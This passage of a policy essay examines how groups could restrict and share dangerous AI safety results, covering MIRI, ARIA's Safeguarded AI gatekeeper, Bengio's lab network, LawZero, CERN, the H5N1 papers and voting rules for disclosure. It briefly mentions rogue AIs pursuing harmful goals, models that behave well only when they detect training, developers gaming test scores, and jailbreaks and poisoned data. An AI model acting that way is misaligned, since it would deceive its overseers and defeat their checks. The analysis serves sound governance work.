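Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020) that the most promising of the private projects had "largely failed". It had looked for a way to build controllable AI without the method behind almost all current systems, which improves a model through a long series of small adjustments. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work, partly because progress was too slow. Soares did not know whether it had failed because the team had made mistakes, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI's yearly spending roughly doubled, from about $3.75 million in 2018 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, though part of the increase came from moving staff during the pandemic.

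Secrecy limited what others could learn from the project's failure, though Soares did not blame it for the failure itself. Nobody can know whether the project would have done better in the open, and ambitious theoretical research often fails in public too. The lesson depends on which of Soares's three explanations is right, and only people inside MIRI had seen enough of the work to judge. If the theory was sound and the team had made mistakes, another group might have succeeded with it. Some of MIRI's own staff stayed on to try to rescue the research, but no outside group had the material to do so.

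The fear about donors proved only partly right. In 2020 MIRI received more than $6 million, including $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. Smaller donors had less information for judging the work. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader argued that withholding most of the work might suit large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. The reader suggested that even for a dangerous project, MIRI could disclose the type of work, the hours spent and whether the project was still active.

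A MIRI employee replied that fear of spreading dangerous ideas was not why the institute published no full list of its outputs and budget. The employee's personal view was that a large research push had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee dated this push to 2020 and 2021, but it was probably the one Soares had described.

MIRI continued to publish some theoretical research. *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, by a researcher joining after an internship at OpenAI, announced that the researcher and MIRI had agreed to make the researcher's own work public by default. A closed organisation can therefore make exceptions for people who would not otherwise join, but it must then trust them to keep what they hear from colleagues out of their papers.

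### ARIA: one secure nonprofit with state money

ARIA's design had more formal protections. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by David Dalrymple with Bengio as scientific director, aimed to get useful work from powerful AI systems without having to trust them. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) described a "gatekeeper" for this purpose. Human experts, assisted by AI, would write a mathematical model of something like an electricity grid and specify which outcomes were unsafe. A powerful AI system would then help produce a controller for the grid and a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stayed below a set limit. A separate program would check the proof, and the grid's operators would use the controller only if the proof passed.

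Technical Area 2 was the machine-learning part of the programme. Its researchers would adapt advanced models to write the mathematical descriptions, reason about them, find the proofs and train the controllers. ARIA expected the results to be dual-use. A system that can plan reliably within an accurate model of a power grid might also help someone attack it. So ARIA's first call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required a process for reviewing every release, whether of a paper, a trained model or a commercial licence.

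ARIA planned to give the whole research agenda to one nonprofit in the United Kingdom, with a single grant of £18 million. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* said that "much research will not be public by default". The nonprofit could share information with similar organisations abroad, particularly where their systems had to work safely together. Elsewhere in the programme, ARIA funded open-source tools and open-access research, so it was restricting publication only in the part it considered most vulnerable to misuse.

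The second call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), excluded companies and universities as direct hosts because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Either could set up an affiliated nonprofit and support it with money, staff or a shared name, as long as the new body had its own board and legal structure. This would have let a frontier developer contribute its expertise without formally controlling the results. But a nonprofit that depends on one company for computing power may find it hard to refuse that company's requests, and ARIA asked applicants how they would obtain enough computing power without weakening their governance.

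ARIA required the nonprofit to have a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served society at large. Social scientists elsewhere in the programme would look for weaknesses in how the nonprofit made those decisions. Staff would work in a secure environment that protected specific ideas for algorithms and model weights, the learned numbers needed to copy a model.

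ARIA changed its rules on intellectual property as the plan developed. In its request for expressions of interest, it allowed patents but expected the nonprofit to protect most inventions as trade secrets. A patent gives its owner legal control over an invention but makes public how the invention works, so it suits a dual-use result badly. A trade secret stays private, but its owner can't stop someone who makes the same discovery independently from using it. In the second call, ARIA asked applicants to propose their own rules, with its standard terms as the default.

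Applicants also had to show that, if they won, other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million, or 20% of ARIA's grant. This would have been a first step towards the nonprofit's independence. But with the minimum outside contribution, ARIA would still have supplied five-sixths of the total, so losing its funding could have ended the work.

Relying on a single host would also have made the rest of the programme vulnerable. Under the planned timetable, the teams building the open-source tools needed the host to approve their requirements by May 2026, and the host would take over maintaining their software in 2027. A delay or security breach at the host could therefore have held up teams that did no restricted work.

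ARIA set aside £1 million for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and warned that it might fund none of them. It stopped the selection around 1 October 2025, when applications for the main grant closed. Dalrymple explained why on 28 November in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose models had improved faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities without a special effort. A dedicated team therefore looked much less valuable, and he told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. The chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

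Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that ARIA moved the £18 million to the open-source tools. The money went from the most closed part of the programme to one of its most open. Ammann also thought early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. In the new plan, "Technical Area 2" means applications of the tools, beginning with cybersecurity. The rules about who may take part are also looser, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now invites proposals from companies, universities and nonprofits.

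Because ARIA stopped before it had chosen a host, nobody learned whether such a nonprofit could attract leading researchers, keep its secrets or make good decisions about what to release. ARIA published the first version of its plan in February 2024, and 21 months later it had no host and had dropped the technical work that the host was to do. Other funders that tie a new organisation to one technical agenda also risk dropping the agenda before the organisation is set up. Rapid progress would be less of a threat to a host that tests each new generation of models, because every new model would give it more to do.

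ARIA later gave a related reason for redirecting another part of the programme, which would have tested the gatekeeper in industry. According to an earlier version of the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. If that is right, a secure host achieves less by hiding general capabilities that people can soon get elsewhere. The argument is weaker for narrower secrets, such as details of a flaw that developers are still fixing. ARIA did not give this reason for cancelling the £18 million grant.

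### Bengio: a network of laboratories

Two years before ARIA cancelled its plan for a single host, its scientific director, Bengio, argued for several in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He was concerned with rogue AIs, powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not a person intended them to. Regulation might fail to prevent such systems, so he wanted researchers to develop defensive AIs that could counter them.

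Bengio thought researchers should keep defensive methods confidential, because criminals or a rogue AI could read anything published about them. He also thought any advances in AI capabilities from the research should stay secret, because rogue AIs would probably draw on the latest published work and the defensive systems would need to be more capable than those AIs.

The research would take place in independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money, and the laboratories would share their progress with one another. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards, pool computing power and some of the funding, and work with a global body that also represented countries outside the network. Some safety methods would go to every country. The laboratories would give universities and companies any discoveries with safe uses in fields such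 as medicine.

Bengio distrusted both companies and governments as hosts. Investors would press a company to increase its market share, giving it a reason to withhold discoveries from the other laboratories and perhaps to sacrifice some safety. A government might use the research to gain a military or economic advantage over other countries, or a political advantage over domestic opponents. The network's rules would therefore forbid the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance. Several governments would negotiate the funding together so that none could set the terms alone.

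#### Are several sites safer than one?

Bengio argues for having several laboratories mainly because a single one could fail in a way that nobody else could correct. Its country might cease to be a democracy, or the laboratory might create a rogue AI. If other laboratories had been sharing its progress, they would have comparably powerful systems to respond with.

Spreading the research across several laboratories means it can continue if one closes or falls under hostile control, as long as another survives. But it also makes leaks more likely, because a leak at any laboratory releases a secret that all of them hold. In the following invented example, each laboratory has a 10% chance of collapsing in a given year and a 5% chance of leaking, and what happens at one has no effect on the others.

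| Number of laboratories | Chance that all of them collapse | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 22.6% |

The second laboratory cuts the chance of total collapse by nine percentage points, and all later ones together cut it by less than one. The chance of a leak rises by roughly four or five points with every laboratory. On these figures, a network of two or three gets nearly all the protection against collapse that a larger one would. Real laboratories would not be fully independent. If they used the same software or depended on the umbrella organisation for computing power, one fault could affect them all. That would make total collapse more likely than in the table, and a leak somewhat less likely.

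The network could reduce leaks by giving each result only to the laboratories that need it. If two of five laboratories held a result, the chance of a leak would be 9.8% instead of 22.6%. But Bengio's answer to a rogue AI depends on wide sharing. If a laboratory kept its most powerful methods to itself, it might pull far ahead, and the others could then do little if its system went wrong. So the capability advances that would do the most damage if leaked are the ones the network would have to share most widely. It could restrict other results, such as the answers to a test on biological weapons, without weakening the balance between laboratories.

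Having more laboratories work on powerful systems also raises the chance that one of them creates a rogue AI. If the chance were 1% a year at each laboratory, the chance that at least one of five did so in a given year would be about 4.9%. The network would then be safer than a single laboratory only if the other four cut the expected harm from a rogue AI by about four-fifths. That depends on how well defensive AIs work against attacking ones, and nobody has good evidence on this. If a rogue system could do most of its damage before anyone responded, a single well-guarded laboratory would be safer.

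#### Would the network spread power?

Bengio worried that strict controls on dangerous AI could give a few laboratories too much power. A network of laboratories would at least prevent one country or company from holding all the most advanced defensive systems. An honest laboratory could also warn the others if a government tried to take over the research.

However, the umbrella organisation could become a new centre of power, because it would set the rules and control shared computing power and part of the money. A country that paid for most of the computing power could threaten to withdraw it, even if every member had an equal vote. Countries outside the network could not inspect the work, so they might see a group of democracies secretly developing powerful AI as a threat, whatever its rules on military use. Bengio wanted a link to a body such as the United Nations partly to keep power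 from gathering in a few rich countries. That link would reassure outsiders only if the global body could learn something about the restricted research, but sharing information with more people would increase the risk of a leak.

### LawZero: one open laboratory

No group of governments has built Bengio's network. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that tries to design AI systems that are safe from the start. Its main project, "Scientist AI", is a system that would make honest predictions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. It might act as a safeguard by estimating whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

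LawZero is a nonprofit focused on safety, as Bengio recommended in 2023, but it has not adopted the rest of his proposed structure. It has no partner laboratories under a multilateral umbrella, and at its launch it relied on philanthropic donors instead of governments.

LawZero also differs from the proposal in its publication practice, as it keeps a public list of its research papers. One of them, by Damiano Fornasiere, Oliver Richardson and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind Scientist AI for non-technical readers. Another discusses whether a model might be able to detect that it is in training, since such a model might behave well only during training. In July 2026, LawZero released a mathematical argument for the safety of its design, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

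Bengio may still hold his earlier view despite LawZero's openness. In 2023 he asked for secrecy about working defences and advances in capability, whereas LawZero's safety argument is theoretical and will persuade other researchers only if they can look for mistakes in it. LawZero may also be holding back other work that a list of its published papers would not show. But Soares's worry about probability theory applies here too. If Scientist AI predicts unusually well, other developers may want the method for systems that do pursue goals, and LawZero would then have to decide whether to keep publishing.

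### CERN: a laboratory that governments own together

Governments could also own and run a laboratory. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, suggested an international AI safety project modelled partly on CERN. It would give leading researchers extensive computing power and access to companies' advanced models. Ho and colleagues warned that companies might refuse this access for security reasons, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies developing the models.

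CERN is an attractive model because it has lasted. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 to build machines that most of them could not have afforded alone. Its members contribute roughly in proportion to their national incomes, and each has one vote on the governing council. No single government can close it by withdrawing.

CERN's founding treaty, however, is a poor fit for restricted research. Article II of the CERN Convention bars the organisation from work for military requirements and says the results of its experimental and theoretical work "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". An AI laboratory with the same duty could not restrict the 400-question test on biological weapons to its members. The article sets no deadline, so it appears to allow delay, and the large experiments at CERN release much of their data years after collecting them. Delaying publication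 would be enough for a flaw that developers can repair, but not for the weapons test.

Governments could write a different treaty for AI that let a laboratory keep its results among the member states. But they would lose part of what makes CERN work, which is the trust that comes from publishing results. Each member would want to know what the others were doing with the results, in case one was secretly getting more out of the laboratory, and countries outside would have to trust that it wasn't developing weapons.

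CERN also shows the risk of depending on one site. In September 2008, nine days after the Large Hadron Collider started up, an electrical fault damaged its magnets and stopped the machine for more than a year. The collider's two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, belong to separate teams that can check each other's findings, and in 2012 both reported the particle now known as the Higgs boson. But neither team can work when the collider they share has broken down. An AI laboratory could recover much faster by keeping copies of its models and data elsewhere, but it would have to guard every copy.

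### The network of national institutes

Governments already cooperate more loosely on AI testing. Several have set up AI safety or security institutes, which test models and study their risks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was formed in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

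The network has no central laboratory. Each government hosts and funds its own institute and decides what to share. Members run joint tests and publish what they learn about testing methods. In 2025, for example, they tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in several languages. Through such exercises, members can check whether different teams get the same result from the same test. But members do not have to share restricted results, and a developer may have given an institute information on condition that it tells nobody else.

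The arrangement has several sites, like Bengio's proposed network, and has the advantage that it already exists. It lacks the independence from governments that Bengio wanted, so a change in national policy can quickly change an institute's work. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both changes moved the emphasis towards national security.

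The network continued through these changes, probably in part because membership requires little. A government can stay in the network while it cuts its institute's budget or stops sharing sensitive findings, so partners that want a restricted research programme to last for years would need firmer commitments from one another. The Frontier Model Forum, a similar arrangement among companies, is also voluntary.

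## Who decides what is withheld, and for how long?

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum and of the network of government institutes decides for itself what to share. This works while each member holds only its own findings. Once several partners hold the same dangerous result, any one of them can release it, and the others cannot undo the release.

### Why partners should not decide alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. Although everyone means well, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and the most optimistic judgement in a group is usually too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues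 call this the unilateralist's curse and compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the goods are worth.

Suppose *N* partners hold a dangerous result, and each independently has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With five partners and a 10% chance each, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A partner that held the result alone would release it 10% of the time, so adding four equally careful partners roughly quadruples the risk.

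The size of *p* depends on how dangerous the result is. In the model Bostrom and colleagues use, each partner's estimate of a publication's value is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If publication would do 1 unit of net harm, at least one of five partners will think it beneficial about 58% of the time. If it would do 2 units, the figure drops to 11%. A mistaken release is therefore most likely for borderline results, where it does less damage, but an 11% chance of a serious mistake is still high.

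Bostrom and colleagues also give a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was prolonging the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues say that one group's view of the public good overrode everyone else's, but they do not say that the magazine was wrong.

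Partners could try to avoid the unilateralist's curse by discussing their reasons before anyone acts. But well-informed people often still disagree, and explaining a dangerous result to more people may itself be hazardous. Each partner could also publish only if the benefit looks large enough to allow for its own likely optimism. Under one set of assumptions, the threshold should be 0.54 units of apparent benefit for two partners and 1 unit for four, but few organisations could work out such a figure for a real decision. Bostrom and colleagues' simplest remedy is for partners to keep their own opinions but act on the group's decision.

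### Choosing a voting rule

Under majority rule, a dangerous result would be released only if at least three of the five partners made the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. The next table compares this with other rules, assuming that each partner also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe result dangerous.

| Votes needed to publish | Chance of releasing a dangerous result | Chance of withholding a safe result |
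|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The rule in the last row gives every partner a veto, so its risk is the opposite of the first row's. A dangerous result almost never gets out, but one overcautious partner can block a safe one. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. In a consortium of competitors, a partner can also use its veto to keep a useful method from other companies and claim safety as the reason.

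The best voting rule depends on how bad a wrong release is compared with a wrong refusal. If the partners meet dangerous and safe results equally often, a simple majority does the least harm as long as neither mistake is more than nine times as bad as the other. If a wrong release is between 9 and 729 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the partners should require four votes. They should require unanimity only above 729. Nobody can measure this ratio exactly, but the range for four votes is wide enough that partners can often tell whether they are in it. For example, helping someone make a weapon is plausibly hundreds of times worse than delaying a useful paper by a year.

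All these figures assume that the partners make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half the time all five rely on the same expert briefing and reach the same verdict, right or wrong. Each partner still misjudges a dangerous result 10% of the time. If any one partner may publish, the chance of a wrong release falls from 41% to about 25%, because there are fewer separate chances of error. But under majority rule the chance rises from 0.9% to 5.4%, and even requiring unanimity leaves it at 5%. When errors are fully correlated, every rule in the table gives 10%, the same as one partner deciding alone.

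Frontier developers recruit from the same small field and read the same threat assessments, so their reviewers' judgments are likely to be somewhat correlated. The correlation will be stronger if the reviewers all consult the same AI model. Partners can reduce it by having voters write down their verdicts before they talk, and by choosing some voters from other fields.

Partners who settle disputes by vote must also decide who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for including people whom the decision will affect, and for excluding any party that intends to publish whatever the outcome. They also discuss the objection that their principle would have silenced Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably would not have leaked them. Bostrom and colleagues answer in part that a wider electorate might have backed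 Ellsberg. A consortium also needs a way to take a decision to a wider group, because a majority of partners could vote to hide a result that embarrasses them all.

### Navaie's review procedure

Besides a voting rule, voters need guidance on what to consider, what they may choose other than full publication, and when to review the decision. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure that covers these points as part of a wider code of conduct for the field. The procedure starts from four disclosure levels.

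| Level | What Navaie would release | What the level limits |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, test methods and overall results | Nothing, apart from legal limits on data |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without the prompts, model weights or attack details that would aid misuse | Content |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders who accept agreed terms | Readers |
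| L3: delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material once the risk has fallen | Timing |

The last column uses a distinction from *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019), which separates what researchers release from when and to whom they release it. The column shows that the levels are not ranked by secrecy. Partners may want to combine three of them by redacting a paper, sharing the full version with a few reviewers and publishing it a year later. Only L3 commits partners to eventual release, so a result that may never become safe to publish belongs at L1 or L2.

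For every restriction, Navaie wants a committee of at least three people: the project's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company may use its internal safety team in place of the outside expert if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but it must name an external reviewer if the research claims to reduce the risk of catastrophe or would help to justify releasing a model. For research that would help to justify a release, Navaie also asks for a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review experiments on human subjects.

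The committee fills in and signs a template with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect.
3. Whether redaction, summary or controlled access would reduce the danger.
4. Which disclosure level applies.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. When it approves a restriction, it keeps the content private but adds an entry to a public log with the disclosure level, the kinds of material withheld, the re-evaluation date and the names of the members who signed.

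Anyone may then appeal through a public channel. They can argue that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction has continued past its end date. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision.

Navaie's procedure is a proposal. Navaie tried out the wider code's scoring system on eight well-known alignment papers, and a second person who scored three of them largely agreed with the first scorer. But Navaie reports no trial of the review committee, and describes the whole code as not yet "a validated intervention".

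### Would it work?

The main burden is reviewers' time. If a consortium produced 40 results a year that might need to be withheld, and three reviewers spent two days on each, the reviews would take 240 working days, more than one full-time job. A large developer could easily staff this. Navaie concedes that the overhead could favour organisations that already have money and privileged access, and wants funders to help the others. A consortium could save time by making one standing decision for each type of result, such as test answers, so that the committee meets only for exceptions.

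Speed is a harder problem, because Navaie sets no deadline and does not specify what happens to a result while the committee considers it. If developers could repair a flaw in a safeguard in two weeks, they should not have to wait three weeks for the committee to meet before they hear about it. Partners could agree that nobody publishes before the committee decides, but that researchers may warn affected developers at once. They would also need to change the rule on incomplete templates. As written, a hurried committee that omits one part may have to refuse the restriction, which leaves the researchers free to publish.

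The committee's make-up is the weakest point. The lead researcher holds one of three seats and may want the credit for a publication. If each member independently had a 10% chance of error, a majority vote would release a dangerous result 2.8% of the time. If the lead researcher always voted to publish, one mistake by either colleague would be enough, and the figure would rise to 19%. If the lead researcher's employer always wanted secrecy, the chance of withholding a safe result would likewise be 19%. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures so that laboratories could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. If the committee had five members and needed four votes to publish, a member who always favoured publication would raise the risk of a wrong release only to about 0.4%, but one who always opposed it would block about a third of safe results.

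Appeals can also bring back the unilateralist's curse. A committee can reverse a restriction but not a release, so each appeal gives a dangerous result another chance to be released. If each review has a 2.8% chance of wrongly releasing it, three independent reviews would release it about 8% of the time. The partners could limit this risk by asking the fresh committee to identify what the first one got wrong or what has changed since. Appeals are harder for outsiders, who can see from the log that a restriction has passed its date but can hardly show that it is too broad without knowing what it covers.

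### The H5N1 papers, 2011–12

Biologists have already had to make such a decision in public. In October 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1 to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that can kill people but seldom spreads between them. Each team had identified mutations that let a version of the virus pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work.

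The government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that could recommend but not order. Late in 2011 the board advised the authors and journals to leave out enough detail that others could not repeat the experiments, as Keim (2012) explains in *The NSABB Recommendations*. This resembled Navaie's L1. The board also wanted something like L2. It urged the government to set up a way to give the missing details to people with a need to know, because public health laboratories might need them to recognise a dangerous strain in nature.

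The government had no system for sharing the redacted data, and American law made it difficult to improvise one. According to CTV News, export control laws apply once researchers have to withhold information from a paper for security reasons. Those laws would have made it impossible to share the redacted data. The board's plan had depended on both redaction and sharing, and only redaction was possible. Journals could either print everything or print a partial account and leave foreign health laboratories without the rest.

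In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting on the dispute favoured publishing both papers in full. Both teams revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision.

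Accounts of the reversal differ. In *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka told Scientific American that the board now better understood the work's value for public health, since viruses already in circulation needed very few mutations to spread in this way. But according to CTV News, one board member said after the meeting that the board would have preferred to stand by redaction but had concluded that it was not feasible. Both accounts may be true, because the 18 people who voted may have had different reasons.

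The health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, while the board was still asking for a controlled-access system. Michael Osterholm, a member who disagreed with the outcome, complained in a letter that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", as CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reported.

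The board endorsed Fouchier's paper with 12 of 18 votes, but would not have done so under a four-fifths rule, which would have required 15. Critics also questioned the neutrality of the people around the board. In *The Fauci factor* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist opposed to such experiments, recalls that three NIH leaders defended the work in the *Washington Post* in December 2011, before either paper had appeared. He argues that nobody had properly weighed the risks against the benefits, and that the article discouraged other virologists from speaking up. This is an opponent's account, but a funder does have a stake in how people judge research it has paid for.

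A consortium needs to have controlled access (L2) in place before anyone needs to use it. Without it, even a committee that reasons well will have to choose between publishing too much and sharing too little.

### US oversight of dual-use biology since 2024

The board saw the H5N1 papers only after the teams had finished the experiments. American policy has since moved towards deciding which experiments the government should fund. The government issued its first policy on overseeing dual-use biology on 29 March 2012 and added others in 2014 and 2017. In May 2024 it merged them into a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of American research universities, warned that the new policy greatly widened the range of work needing review and placed "substantial new burdens" on institutions.

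The 2024 policy barely took effect. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that the order superseded its plans for the policy and that it would refuse new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. Such research makes a virus, bacterium or other biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. In June NIH began ending support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspending the rest.

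The US Government's permanent replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life-science research involving countries or institutions of concern. Officials no longer rely on lists of agents and now judge a project by its likely outcomes. If a project might become dangerous gain-of-function research, an agency can fund it only after a review meant to ensure that it will not become such research.

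The review begins with the lead researcher stating in writing whether the project might fall under the ban. If it might, a committee at the researcher's institution, with at least five expert members and no conflicts of interest, helps assess the risks and benefits. A single national body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases. That body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

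The policy adds a time limit and a penalty, which Navaie's procedure lacks, and keeps researchers off the committee that judges their work. The national body's independence is less certain. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" reviewer, but the agencies that fund the research set it up, and government officials sit on it. By 2025, members of Congress had introduced bills for an independent board with the power to approve funding, according to GAO, the congressional audit office.

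The policy is much less strict about publication. Journals "should consider" reviewing risky papers more strictly, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. The health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says the government does not intend to impede publication. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a different complaint from ASM, the American microbiologists' society, which warned that the policy defines several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would hamper the country's response to future outbreaks.

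The system is still in transition. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, projects that researchers have flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold until the agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the national body. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the body and 17 November for guidance to institutions, which then have until 16 January 2027 to form their own committees. The pause, which began in 2025, has affected the many projects on hold more than any reviewer's judgement has.

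AI safety partners could borrow the idea of an early review. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested assessing risks at the start of a project, but warned that this is difficult in AI because many methods are general. It is easier for a test of dangerous knowledge, because the people writing it know what it will contain. American biology policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved, so partners who build a test for AI models still have to make their own decision about releasing it.

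### Taking the 400-question test through the procedure

Five partners have built the test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and some would like to publish it. Developers will use the scores when deciding whether to release models, so Navaie's strictest requirements apply, including a standing committee and minutes. The partners appoint five people to the committee: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the project, two biosecurity experts whom no partner employs, and a university specialist in testing. Making any part of the test public requires four votes, and all five partners promise before the vote to abide by the result.

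The committee first sets out who could misuse the test. It worries most about someone with some laboratory training who lacks the practical knowledge in the answers. It also considers developers, who could use the questions and answers to game their scores.

The experts give a rough estimate (invented here) of a 1 in 1,000 chance that publication would contribute to an attack killing 10,000 people, which is an expected loss of 10 lives. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. But even one expected death is a strong reason not to publish if outside scientists can check the test without publication. Publication would also almost certainly damage the test as a measuring tool.

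The committee then looks for ways to reduce the danger. Removing the answers would help, but the questions would still show an attacker which practical problems matter, and developers could have experts answer them. Publishing only overall scores would be safe, but readers would learn little about what the test measures. Controlled access would let a few outside specialists check the questions and answers.

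Three members vote to publish the questions without the answers, and two vote against. Publication requires four votes, so the questions stay restricted. All five agree to publish one sample question with the dangerous details removed. The committee can now assign a level to each part.

| Part of the test | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How the partners wrote and checked the questions, broad topics, overall scores | L0 | Readers need it to interpret the scores, and it gives little help to an attacker |
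| One sample question | L1 | It shows the style and difficulty without a usable answer |
| All 400 questions and answers | L2 | Vetted specialists can check them, and publication would be irreversible |

The committee rejects L3 for the full test because no repair would make the answers harmless and a fixed publication date would only postpone the danger.

The decision takes effect on 1 February 2027. The committee will review it on 1 February 2028, or sooner if the questions leak, leading models score so well that the test no longer separates them, or someone else publishes equivalent material. The public log lists the levels, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the five members' names. Publishing the names creates a risk in this case, because anyone who wants the answers can find out who has seen them.

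If a university appeals to have the test questions released, at least three of the five people who hear the appeal must be new to the case. They will need to see the full test to judge whether the restriction is too broad.

At the review, the committee will have to consider its two reasons for secrecy separately. By 2028 the test may be too easy for models, in which case the partners can retire it and will no longer need to protect the scores. But the answers could still be as useful to an attacker. If so, the committee would release only the questions that the biosecurity experts judge harmless at that point, and set a new date for the rest.

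## How can partners share results they do not publish?

A committee can decide in an afternoon to put the 400-question test under controlled access, but someone then has to deliver it. The plan for the H5N1 papers failed at that step. Partners who expect to exchange restricted results for years need standing rules about what they will share, what recipients may do with it and where it is kept.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

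The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, runs the main working example in AI of sharing unpublished results. Its founders asked it in July 2023 to build secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum first spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers deciding what they could exchange. It also tested the idea on work that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards, the Forum notified researchers in similar jobs at the other companies.

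The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three categories of information that members may share under a deliberately narrow agreement.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
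| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission | Details of an attacker or a method of attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

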